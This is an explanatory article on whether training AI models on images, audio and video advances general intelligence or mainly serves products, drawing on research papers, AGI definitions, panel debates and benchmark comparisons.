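# Does multimodal training make AI more generally intelligent, or mainly more useful as a product?

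## What multimodal training is, and three ways it could matter for general intelligence

Multimodal training means training one AI model on more than one kind of data, or modality. The main modalities are text, images, audio and video. The language models behind chatbots began with text alone, but leading models now also accept images, and many handle audio and video. People disagree about whether this makes the models more intelligent in general. Some researchers regard sight and hearing as steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Others think that most of the intelligence comes from language and that the other modalities mainly add features customers want, such as asking questions about a photograph. A third group thinks that general intelligence also requires a model of how the physical world changes, or a body.

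Much of the argument depends on when images are added during training and whether the model is ever trained to predict them.

### From words and pictures to tokens

A language model reads and predicts text in units called tokens. A token may be a single character, part of a word or a whole short word. Google says that a token in its Gemini models is about four characters, and that 100 tokens make 60 to 80 English words. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability of coming next to every token in its vocabulary, the full list of possible tokens. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue almost any text.

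Engineers split images into patches so that a model can process them alongside text. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) shrink each image to 224 × 224 pixels and divide it into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Each patch is a list of 588 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A single layer of multiplications turns that list into a vector of the same length as those for text tokens, and the network then processes both together. These patches are continuous, meaning they are not drawn from a fixed vocabulary. The alternative is a tokenizer that replaces each patch with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook, turning the image into a string of discrete codes that can share a vocabulary with text. Kan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *VIVAS*, use a codebook of 150,000 entries. Many systems also first pass the image through a vision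 encoder, a network already trained to summarise images.

Most models treat video as a series of still images. Audio can also be turned into an image, called a spectrogram, that shows which frequencies sound at each moment, as the introductory essay *Multimodality and Large Multimodal Models (LMMs)* explains. According to Google's *Understand and count tokens*, a small image takes 258 tokens, a second of video 263 and a second of audio 32. A minute of video therefore takes 15,780 tokens, about as many as 9,500 to 12,600 words of English would. A minute of speech takes 1,920 tokens, while a 150-word transcript would take about 190 to 250. The transcript loses the intonation and pauses, but the difference still suggests that token counts are a poor measure of how much information an input contains.

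### Late fusion and native training

Late fusion is the older and cheaper way to build a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Developers train a language model first and then connect an image encoder to it. For example, the developers of Flamingo (2022) trained an image encoder on pictures and their captions, froze both it and a finished language model called Chinchilla, and trained only new layers between the two. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same three parts in recent systems: an encoder, a mapping network and a language model. Some developers now go on to train all three together.

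In native multimodal training, also called early fusion, one model learns from text and other modalities together from the start. Usage varies slightly. Shukor and colleagues call any design with a separate image encoder "late fusion", even one they train from scratch. They found that early and late fusion performed about equally well at equal compute.

The order of training matters a great deal for the question of intelligence. A late-fusion model learns its facts and reasoning from text before it is trained on any images, so a good score on a visual puzzle may owe little to the image training. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained from scratch for this reason in *Beyond Language Modeling*, a study from Meta and New York University, because starting with a pretrained language model makes it hard to separate what the joint training taught from what the model inherited. Training from scratch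 is expensive, however. Tong and colleagues' default model has 2.3 billion parameters, and Shukor and colleagues fitted their results on models with up to about 4 billion active parameters. The best-controlled evidence therefore comes from models far smaller than the leading products.

### What the model has to predict

A second distinction is between understanding (taking images, audio or video as input) and generation (producing them as output). The two call for different training objectives.

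Training needs a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. This measure is the loss, and lower is better. For text the standard loss is cross-entropy:

text loss = −Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and x₁ to xᵢ₋₁ are the tokens before it. p is the probability the model assigned to xᵢ given those earlier tokens, log is the natural logarithm, and Σᵢ sums over all positions. If the model gave the right token a probability of 0.9, that position adds about 0.11 to the loss; at 0.25, it adds about 1.39. Papers usually report the average loss per token or its exponential, called perplexity. An average loss of 1.39 is a perplexity of about 4, the same uncertainty as choosing among four equally likely tokens.

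Continuous patches have no vocabulary, so there is no list of probabilities to score. Tong and colleagues use flow matching instead. They take a clean image z₀ (strictly, the numbers that an encoder has computed from it), draw random noise ε of the same size, and pick a random time t between 0 and 1. Then they blend the two:

zₜ = (1 − t)ε + t z₀

At t = 0 the blend zₜ is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean image. The model receives the blend, the time and the context, for instance a caption. From these it predicts a velocity v, the direction and speed at which the blend must move to reach the clean image. Because the path is a straight line, the right answer is always z₀ − ε, and the loss is the squared error:

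image loss = average of ‖v(zₜ, t, context) − (z₀ − ε)‖²

The squared double bars mean the sum of the squared differences over all the numbers in the image, and the average is over images, noise and times. Suppose one of those numbers is 0.8 in the clean image, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The blend is then −0.1 and the correct velocity is 1.2, so a prediction of 1.0 adds 0.2², or 0.04, to the sum. To generate a picture, the trained model starts from noise and follows its predicted velocities in 25 small steps, and a decoder then turns the result into pixels. During training, Tong and colleagues add the text loss to three times the image loss.

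Developers who use discrete image codes can apply cross-entropy to images as well as text. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) points out that the image loss measures how well a model fits the codes of one particular tokenizer, so it is not comparable to a loss on text.

Many multimodal models take in images but never have to predict them, because their developers compute the loss on text tokens only. Flamingo was trained this way. So were the native models of Shukor and colleagues, which shows that a model can train on images from the start without learning to predict them. *DV-SFT* (2026) notes that the image tokens in such a model get feedback only indirectly, through the correctness of the final text. If the caption is "a dog on a beach", the loss doesn't reward the network for retaining the number of waves.

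Kan and colleagues tested the effect of this omission by training otherwise similar models on 500 billion tokens, with and without a loss on image codes. Adding the loss raised scores on all twelve benchmarks when the codes combined the shapes in an image with its meaning. Scores rose from 51.0 to 56.3 on a test of two-dimensional vision and from 60.2 to 63.4 on questions about documents. But adding the loss lowered all twelve scores when the codes came from a tokenizer trained on pixels alone. Predicting images can thus improve a model's vision, but only with a suitable code. All twelve benchmarks include images, so the experiment doesn't show whether any effect carries over to text.

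### Compute, and what counts as a fair comparison

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Shukor and colleagues use the usual estimate

C = 6ND

where C is the compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 stands for six operations per parameter and token, two to make the prediction and four to correct it. A model of 1.5 billion parameters that trains on 300 billion tokens uses 2.7 × 10²¹ operations. (A separate image encoder adds a term of its own.) The formula makes no difference between kinds of token. At a fixed size and budget, every image token takes the place of a text token.

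This matters for measuring cross-modal transfer, which is an improvement in one modality caused by training on another. To detect it, researchers compare a multimodal model with a text-only baseline trained in the same way, and they have to decide what to hold equal. Tong and colleagues trained their baseline on 520 billion text tokens and their multimodal models on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens, so the multimodal models used about twice the compute. If the multimodal models did better on text, that would show that the multimodal tokens helped, but not that they helped more than another 520 billion text tokens would have.

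### Three claims about intelligence and one about products

Writers on multimodal models often make several arguments at once. *Multimodality and Large Multimodal Models (LMMs)* recommends such models because healthcare and robotics need them, they give users a more flexible interface, and a model that learns from both text and images should outperform one that learns from either alone. Tong and colleagues call text a lossy compression of reality and then warn that good text is running out. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others, so it helps to name each one.

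The transfer claim is that training on other modalities improves a model's reasoning even on text-only tasks. The rationale is that writers leave out what everyone can see, so a model that has learned from video how objects fall and block one another might better answer a written question about stacking boxes. Researchers can test this causal claim by comparing the model with a text-only baseline. If it is true, training on images is worthwhile even for customers who never upload one.

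The perception claim is that perceiving is part of general intelligence. On this view, gaining vision in itself makes a model more generally intelligent, whatever happens to its scores on text tasks. Experiments with text tasks can't refute this claim, because it depends largely on how one defines general intelligence.

The data claim holds that other modalities can supply training data when text runs short. Tong and colleagues describe high-quality text as close to exhaustion and the visual world as an endless source. A single hour of video comes to about 947,000 tokens at Google's rate. But if the aim is a model that reasons better in text, those tokens help only as far as what the model learns from them transfers to text, so the data claim depends on the transfer claim. The two are independent only if the aim is a model that predicts more of the world than its texts.

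The product claim is that multimodal training helps only with tasks that include images, sound or video. This contradicts the transfer claim but not the perception claim, because someone can believe that sight adds nothing to a model's reasoning in text and still consider a model more general if it can see. Two people who agree on every experimental result may therefore still disagree about whether sight itself makes a model more general.

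### How definitions settle part of the question

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It has ten domains worth 10% each, and a score of 100% means AGI. Two of the domains are visual processing and auditory processing, so a system that can neither see nor hear can score at most 80% under these weights.

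That figure is lower under the detailed test descriptions, because several other domains include items with pictures or sound. The table assumes a system that reads and writes only text and earns full marks wherever a test has a text version.

| Domain | Items out of reach | Most it can score |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Popular culture (faces, songs): 1 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | None | 10 |
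| Mathematics | None | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Pattern puzzles in visual form: 2 | 8 |
| Working memory | Auditory, visual and cross-modal memory: 8 | 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall of films and designs: 2; links between faces, voices and names: up to 2 | 6–8 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Naming objects on a screen, sketching: 2 | 8 |
| Visual processing | All: 10 | 0 |
| Auditory processing | All: 10 | 0 |
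| Speed | Moving a pointer: 1 | 9 |
| Total | | 62–64 |

Under this definition, a perfect text-only system would lack more than a third of general intelligence. The same weights also affect measured progress. Hendrycks and colleagues scored the 2023 text-only version of GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Of the 30-point difference, 10 points came from visual and auditory processing and 2 from visual and cross-modal working memory. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, which mostly doesn't depend on the senses.

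This supports the perception claim only as far as one accepts the list and its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues call other weightings reasonable, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) includes the treatment of modality among the choices that their source theory leaves open. Their list also omits six physical or sensory domains that appear in an earlier list of 16 human abilities, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they want to measure the mind, not its sensors or actuators. That is a fair reason to leave out touch, but eyes and ears are sensors too. Their best defence for including vision and hearing is that items such as mental rotation measure processing after the image has arrived. Even so, an adult who can neither see nor hear, and who reads by touch, would lose many of the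 same points, and few people would call that adult's intelligence less general.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind take a less strict view. They list perception among ten faculties and expect a system with a serious weakness in any of them to fail at some things most people can do. But they treat taking in text directly as a separate form of perception, alongside sight and hearing, and say in a footnote that a system may not need every modality to behave intelligently, although each is likely to bring some benefit. They don't specify how to combine the scores within a faculty, so their framework doesn't set a maximum score for a text-only system.

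OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI by economic value, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", though heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's newer principles put less weight on AGI. Under this definition, perception matters only as far as paid work requires it. A text-only system could qualify if most valuable work can be done through text, which is a question about the economy. If sight lets a model do more paid work, adding it is progress towards AGI by definition, so the contrast between a more intelligent model and a more useful one largely disappears. Bergmann and Downie (2024), in *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, object that this standard leaves out abilities that are hard to price, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues reject it because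 a product can earn billions of dollars without being intelligent, as the iPhone has.

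## The view that images, audio and video are a route to general intelligence

People who expect multimodal training to lead to general intelligence make four arguments: text records only part of the world, good text is running out while video is plentiful, knowledge learned from one modality should help in others, and human intelligence grew out of perception. Many people accept all four, but the arguments have different premises, and different experiments could undermine them.

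### The question in Shanghai

Five researchers debated this question at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 18 July 2026, according to 智东西's *WAIC五位首席科学家交锋* (2026). Lin Dahua, chief scientist of the AI company SenseTime and chair of the discussion, observed that nearly every leading model can now interpret other media as well as text. Lin asked whether this was an extension of the language model or the start of the next kind of intelligence. Qiu Xipeng of Fudan University answered that intelligence still depends on language. Zhang Xiangyu, chief scientist of the start-up StepFun, thought the choice of modality mattered less than whether a model can keep learning from its own experience.

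Zhao Deli, chief scientist of Alibaba's DAMO Academy, argued that multimodal models are the next paradigm. He listed four paths to intelligence: large language models, robots that work in open spaces, simulations of digital life, and interaction through neural signals. He said that all four draw on the signals that give rise to human intelligence, and that none relies on a single modality. He also argued that a model can learn intelligence from video just as it can from text, because video models compress human behaviour as language models compress knowledge.

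The compression here is literal. If a model gives the next token a probability of p, a computer can store that token in about −log₂ p bits, which is two bits at 0.25 and 0.15 at 0.9. The cross-entropy loss is therefore the length of the compressed text in other units, and a model can reduce it only by finding regularities. To predict what someone will do after filling a kettle, a video model has to learn something about people. But most of the bits in a video describe other things, such as leaves, shadows and camera noise, whereas somebody chose nearly every word in a text. Zhang made a similar point on the panel, saying that language is dense in information, which suits models that learn by imitation, while visual signals are sparse and high-dimensional. Zhao's parallel holds only if behaviour makes up enough of what a video model has to predict, or if developers find a training objective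 that ignores the rest.

### Google's reasons

Google wrote in *Introducing Gemini*, its December 2023 launch announcement, that models assembled from separately trained parts can describe images but "struggle with more conceptual and complex reasoning". Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, explained more fully why Gemini was multimodal in an interview with Albergotti (2025), *Demis Hassabis on what's next after his Nobel Prize*. His first reasons concerned products. Project Astra, a planned universal assistant, has to understand its user's surroundings, and so does a robot. He later added a scientific reason: "ultimately, we want a world model, not just a language model". A world model predicts how an environment will change, and Hassabis wanted Gemini to plan and reason with one.

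Hassabis still held this view in 2026. In May he told Semafor that "an AGI is going to have to understand the physical world". He also thought that AI would almost certainly need to plan in pictures, as people do, but said it might find a way around this. At Cannes in June, an interviewer asked whether a text-based model that can improve itself, such as Anthropic's Mythos, could lead to AGI, or whether AGI would take a multimodal approach. According to the transcript in AI科技大本营's *现代AI九成突破都来自我们* (2026), Hassabis replied that a complete AGI must also understand the physical world, and he again mentioned robots and smart glasses.

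Much of this is the perception claim. 程 (2026) reports in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* that Hassabis wants an AGI to have the full range of human cognitive abilities, and a system that can't interpret its surroundings falls short of that by definition. The transfer claim appears more clearly in Albergotti's introduction, which describes Google's strategy as a bet that reasoning would come through multimodal training data. Google's decision to build Gemini this way is weak evidence for the scientific reasons, because the commercial reasons alone would have justified the same design.

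### Text leaves out much of the world

Tong and colleagues illustrate the first argument with Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that objects cast on a wall. They write that language models can describe the shadows but have never seen the objects. The models handle symbols well but miss the detailed physics, geometry and causality of the physical world. Liu Ziwei of Nanyang Technological University used the same image in Shanghai and called language a low-dimensional projection of reality.

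*The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, an essay on a researcher's website, uses more than 90 words to describe a photograph of a boat between two forested slopes, and still leaves out the pattern of the ripples, the shape of the rocks and the exact green of each tree.

The argument depends on three premises: text omits a great deal, the missing information matters for general intelligence, and a model can't reconstruct it from the text it has. The photograph supports the first, which hardly anyone disputes. The third is the doubtful one, because although no single sentence about a spilled glass contains the physics of water, a language model trains on huge numbers of such sentences and on physics textbooks. Video also omits information, since a camera flattens depth and doesn't record weight or touch.

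Shane Gu and Dumitru Erhan of Google DeepMind disagreed on a panel summarised in AI Engineer's *SOTA Generative Media Panel* (2026). Gu argued that people perceive some things more finely than ordinary vocabulary can describe. Erhan doubted that anyone had yet shown a fundamental limit, because the failures he saw in generated audio looked fixable with more or better data.

Researchers can test the third premise by asking text-only and multimodal models the same physical and spatial questions in words. If text-only models keep doing worse however much text they train on, the missing information matters and text can't supply it. If they catch up, text contains enough information to answer those questions.

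### Good text is finite and video is plentiful

Liu compared text to fossil fuel, a stock that people took a long time to build up and that will run out, and multimodal data to the next source of energy. In January 2025 Hassabis said the shortage of real-world data was one reason gains from pretraining were harder to get than before. He also said video held unused data, since Google's models were using only about one frame per second and he thought they could use 50. At 258 tokens a frame, that would raise an hour of video from under a million tokens to more than 46 million. But neighbouring frames at that rate are nearly identical, so most of the extra tokens would carry little new information.

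Also, only some of the available video is useful for training. Liu said that most footage on the internet is fairly static and that long tasks, such as housework or a day at a job, are hard to record. Data from robots is even scarcer. Zhao recalled that 100,000 hours of robot data was impressive a year earlier. Developers now talk of several hundred thousand hours, which he considers far too little to train a model to the standard of GPT-3.5. At one frame per second and 258 tokens per frame, 100,000 hours comes to about 93 billion tokens, less than a fifth of the text that Tong and colleagues used for their small baseline.

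A fair test would train two models on the same stock of text, then spend the same amount of remaining compute on further passes over that text for one and on video for the other. If the model trained on video reasons better in text, video can make up for the shortage of text. If repeating the text works as well, the abundance of video doesn't help with that shortage, though it may still help a model understand video.

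### Knowledge from one modality should help in others

Google's researchers describe this as a hope. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has since taken over Google DeepMind, discusses Gemini Omni, a model that understands several modalities and generates video. He says Google trained these abilities jointly, and "the hope, of course, is that everything transfers". His colleague Oriol Vinyals says objects in generated video used to disappear when they turned, and developers had to design around such failures. He says consistency now emerges from training at scale on a wider mix of data.

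The transfer claim requires video to improve reasoning in text, but Kavukcuoglu's example is of the reverse, that a better understanding of text should help the model simulate the world. Hassabis told Albergotti that specialised data sometimes improves general reasoning, but his examples were mathematics and coding, which are mostly text. He said multimodal data was difficult to add without harming language.

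Vinyals came closer in a May 2026 interview, which Z Finance's *对话Gemini负责人* (2026) gives in Chinese. He said Google already sees constructive transfer from one modality to another, but he wasn't sure that images and video had reached their "GPT moment", when training on them yields broad understanding as training on text did. He gave no measurements. The researchers on the AI Engineer panel thought that images and video clearly help each other and saw good reason to generate sound together with video. They were much less sure about training on coding and video together, which might use up resources for no benefit.

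The decisive test is whether a multimodal model beats a text-only baseline, ideally one trained with the same total compute. If a small multimodal model failed this test, that would be weaker evidence against the view than if a large one did, because Vinyals attributes Google's results to scale and to years of work on the training recipe.

### Human intelligence grew out of perception

Kataoka, Fukuhara and colleagues (2026), in *Visual General Intelligence*, point out that advanced eyes appeared roughly half a billion years ago, while human language is very recent. They take this as a sign that vision may be a foundation of intelligence as well as a source of input. Zhao made a similar argument using animals, pointing out that cheetahs hunt and ants navigate with great skill without having learned to do so through language.

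Hassabis bases his version on neuroscience. Albergotti (2026) recounts in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science* that Hassabis studied patients with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. In a 2007 paper, he reported that memory and imagination seem to share a mechanism, which recombines pieces of past experience. He now calls imagination "a type of simulation" and cites Einstein, who pictured trains moving at nearly the speed of light. On this view, a model that has learned from video could also try out possibilities before it acts.

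The evolutionary argument shows that perception can come before intelligence, but not that it must, and most animals with good eyes never developed anything like general intelligence. Kataoka and colleagues themselves note that GPT-3 gained broad abilities without images, sound or a body. The comparison with animals is also imperfect because animals, as Zhao said, learn through interaction, imitation and feedback, while a model trained on recordings gets no feedback from the world.

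Hassabis's own test for AGI would also use little video. According to 程, he would give a system only the scientific knowledge that existed in 1901 and see whether it could derive what Einstein published in 1905. Hardly any film existed in 1901, so a system that passed would have learned almost entirely from text.

If perception is the foundation for language, as the argument claims, a model that first learns from video should need less text to reach a given level of language ability. If it needs just as much text, developers can infer little about how to train a model from the order in which perception and language evolved.

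### Learning mainly from video and audio

In the most radical version of the view, text is no longer a main source of training. *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* argues for this on the grounds that transfer between text and images "has not been observed at all" and that adding vision often makes a language model worse at reasoning in text. That is too strong if Vinyals is right about what Google has observed. Tong and colleagues also found that text prediction improved slightly on one of two collections when they added video.

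The essay attributes weak transfer between images and text to how poorly they match. The caption "a dog playing in a park" omits the breed, the pose, the light and the layout of the scene. Video and audio match far better because a slamming door produces the picture and the noise at the same moment, and nobody has to label either. The essay therefore predicts that in perhaps five to ten years the most powerful multimodal systems will learn mainly from video and audio, and that text will remain as a convenient interface for people. Its example is Veo 3, a Google model that generates video and sound together. However, good lip-syncing is a narrow skill and is little evidence of reasoning. Varying the detail in captions would test the explanation better. If the poor match is the obstacle, transfer between images and text should grow as captions become more detailed.

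In *Visual General Intelligence*, Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind expects video models to do for vision what language models did for text, because of how they are trained. A model that only has to label a cow can succeed by recognising the grass around it, while a model that generates the scene has to get the cow, the grass and the shadows right. Geirhos reports that Veo 3 can outline objects, sharpen images and solve some mazes without training for these tasks. Another contributor, Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg, also wants vision to come first, with language added later as an interface. But Asano doesn't think larger video models will be enough, because they don't keep learning as the world changes.

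Vinyals describes the hardest test, which is to train a model on every image and video ever made, with no text, and see whether it reaches the understanding that language models get from text. He has probably not seen this happen and isn't sure that it is necessary. Success would also be hard to measure. If a model has trained on text as well as video, it can repeat an explanation of gravity from the text, so researchers can't tell from its answer whether it learned about gravity from video. Vinyals suggests training a video model and a language model separately and then aligning their internal representations, as researchers once did to translate between languages without paired sentences. The language model's training text would have to contain nothing about gravity, because otherwise the explanation could still come from that text.

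## The view that language carries the intelligence and other media mainly serve products

Supporters of the opposing view accept that text leaves out much of the world, but they think it contains most of what a model needs to reason. They believe other media mainly widen the range of problems that customers can bring to a model. They argue partly from the nature of language and partly from what AI companies choose to build.

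### What language gives a model

Words already sort the world into the categories people reason with. A photograph of one man handing money to another doesn't show whether he is repaying a debt or paying a bribe, and no photograph can show what would have happened if a bridge had been weaker. Text can state these things directly, with words like "owe" and "if". Proofs and worked solutions also put each step after the steps it depends on. To predict the next line of a proof, a model has to learn something about how that line follows from the earlier ones.

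Text also carries more usable knowledge per token. The sentence "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower" takes about 19 to 25 tokens at Google's rate, while one second of video takes 263. To learn the same fact from video, a model would need footage of kettles and thermometers at several altitudes, and it would still have to work out that pressure was the cause. A model can also consult only a limited number of tokens at once. Zhang Xiangyu of StepFun said at the Shanghai panel, as 智东西 reports, that pictures are much harder to condense than text when they fill that space.

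This advantage holds for facts that people have put into words, but a picture may record the layout of a room or the way a cloth folds more compactly than text.

Some of the recent gains in mathematics and coding came through text. In both fields, a computer can often check an answer. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the reasoning in the successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used this method to train a language model called R1-Zero. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the model's average score on a 2024 mathematics contest for American school students rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Images can't explain that gain, because the model had trained only on text, but the experiment doesn't show whether a model also trained on images would have gained more.

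More recent results are harder to attribute. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these two versions of one model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. A formal proof is entirely text, but the model also accepts images, so its success doesn't show how much of its ability comes from text.

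Two of the Shanghai panellists explained why language models lead without treating language as essential to intelligence. Zhang attributed the lead to current training methods, which rely on fixed data that people have gathered, cleaned and organised. Liu Ziwei called it luck, because the internet had been accumulating text for 20 years and the games industry had already driven development of the chips. If either is right, language was the easiest place to start, and its lead could shrink once models learn more from their own actions.

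### Qiu Xipeng's position

Qiu Xipeng, the panellist who held that intelligence still depends on language, wants multimodal research to concentrate on aligning other media with language rather than replacing it. Qiu agreed that today's models are far from understanding the world. In Qiu's view, they lack not only extra modalities but also context, meaning a grasp of the complicated situations in which people act. More pictures and video won't supply that context on their own. Developers will probably also need software around the model that turns a real situation into information the model can use.

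Suppose a camera shows a pan of oil smoking on a stove. Recognising the smoke takes perception, but to help, a system must also take into account that the cook has gone to answer the door and that water would make an oil fire worse. The cook's absence is context, and people mostly pass on the fact about water in words.

Qiu also had a practical reason for putting language first. Coding models and agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, have already made their breakthrough, so Qiu would push them as far as they can go and then have them design future multimodal models. Even someone who thinks AGI must be able to see could accept this plan, because an AI that is good enough at research would speed up work on any design. The plan's weak point is data, since a coding agent that can invent a better training method still can't supply footage of housework or factory shifts that nobody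 has recorded.

Google's practice gives Qiu some support on alignment. *Gemini Omni Flash*, Google DeepMind's model card for a video-generating system, reports that Google labelled the audio and video in the system's training data with text captions at different levels of detail. So even a model that produces video learned about its clips partly through words. However, it would need captions anyway, because users ask for videos in words.

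### What the leading models take in and produce

The specifications of late 2026 give little sign that companies' best reasoning models produce images or video. One might expect them to if the companies believed that learning to do so made a model reason better. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, lists text and images as inputs and text as the only output for *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*. TrustList, a software directory, lists the same for OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra*. The table adds Kimi's description of Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (anyone can download its parameters), and some models that the same companies offer for other purposes.

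| Model | Takes in | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Text, images | Text |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Text, images | Text |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | Text, images | Text |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google, cheaper and older) | Text, images, audio, video | Text |
| Kimi K2.5 (China, open weights) | Text, images, video | Text |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (OpenAI, for voice) | Text, images, audio | Text, audio |
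| Gemini Omni Flash (Google, for video) | Text, images, audio, video | Video with sound |

The row for Gemini 4 Argon may be incomplete. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), the model card for an earlier model in the family, lists audio and video as inputs, and Google would have had little reason to drop them. OpenAI's flagships can also get pictures by calling a tool, though their own output is text. CometAPI's *Sekilas tentang GPT-6 Astra*, a reseller's page, lists image generation among the tools of GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra.

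Even Google, whose researchers hope that everything transfers, has separate models for these jobs. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* has one card for Gemini 4 Argon and others for the company's video, image, speech and music models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents the flagship as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* emphasises professional documents, coding and computer use, which requires a model to interpret what is on a screen.

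### Text output and text-only models in the rankings

A model that produces only text can still rank high. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of nine tests, with 65 points. In the October edition, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced before Fable 5.2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. Google, unlike Anthropic, also makes video and music models.

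Google leads on Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reports that in the week to 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points and Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh with 1,503. Under the usual formula for these scores, a 24-point lead means that voters would prefer Gemini's answer to Claude's only about 53% of the time. IT之家 notes that the ranking measures preference, not ability.

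What the Index tests matters more here than how it ranks the models. Coding and science make up half of its weight and knowledge work another quarter. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists MMMU-Pro, a test with image-based questions, among the additional evaluations that don't count towards the score. The definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, gives a fifth of its weight to seeing and hearing. A high Index score therefore shows that a model does excellent work in text and code, but is little help in judging whether such work amounts to general intelligence.

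Models that can't take in images were close rivals around the start of 2026 but have since fallen behind the leaders. Kimi's comparison of K2.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, used DeepSeek's score on the questions without images because that model reads only text. By October, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose flagships all accept images, held the first six places in the Index. A text-only model could therefore rank no higher than seventh, with at most 50 points against the leader's 58.

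This may have little to do with images. Text-only models are most likely to come from Chinese open-weight developers, and that whole group trails, including the developers that train on images. The group's best model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46, and the gap between open-weight models and the leader had just widened from 3 points to 12. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 led among the open-weight models already available for download. According to IT之家, no Chinese model reached the top 20 of Arena's overall ranking, although Alibaba's Qwen4-Max came 18th in Arena's separate ranking of agents.

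### GPT-4 with and without vision

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives exam results for GPT-4 with and without vision, and for the older, text-only GPT-3.5. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 avoids some of the differences that arise when comparing models from different companies.

| Exam (maximum score) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 without vision | GPT-4 with vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, for lawyers (400) | 213 | 298 | 298 |
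| LSAT, for law schools (180) | 149 | 161 | 163 |
| SAT reading and writing (800) | 670 | 710 | 710 |
| SAT mathematics (800) | 590 | 690 | 700 |
| GRE quantitative (170) | 147 | 157 | 163 |
| GRE verbal (170) | 154 | 165 | 169 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (150) | 36 | 36 | 30 |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest (150) | 30 | 48 | 60 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round (60) | 24 | 38 | 36 |

GPT-4 scored the same with and without vision on the bar exam and in SAT reading and writing. With vision, it scored 12 points higher on the AMC 12 but 6 points lower on the AMC 10, a similar contest for younger students. It also scored 4 points higher on the GRE verbal section, which tests reading and vocabulary and requires almost no vision, so some of these differences are probably chance. On eight of the nine exams, the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without vision was larger than the gain from adding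 vision. In SAT mathematics, the two gains were 100 points and 10 points.

These results fit the language-first view, although the exams are mostly text, so vision had few chances to help. A more serious limit is that OpenAI withheld the details of how it trained GPT-4. The version without vision may never have been trained on images, or it may have been trained on them and then tested without the pictures. The comparison shows what image training contributes to reasoning only if that version never trained on images; otherwise it shows how many questions depend on a picture.

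### What happened to Sora, voice modes and image generators

Consumer products are among the things companies give up when chips are short. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a model that generates video with dialogue and sound effects, and an app for sharing the videos. OpenAI wrote that such systems would be critical for training AI models that deeply understand the physical world. According to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*, the app soon topped the iPhone's App Store. It also drew complaints from copyright holders.

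On 24 March 2026, less than six months after the launch, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. The app and website went offline on 26 April, and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives 24 September as the closing date for the service that let other companies' software use the model. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reports that OpenAI also ruled out video generation in ChatGPT.

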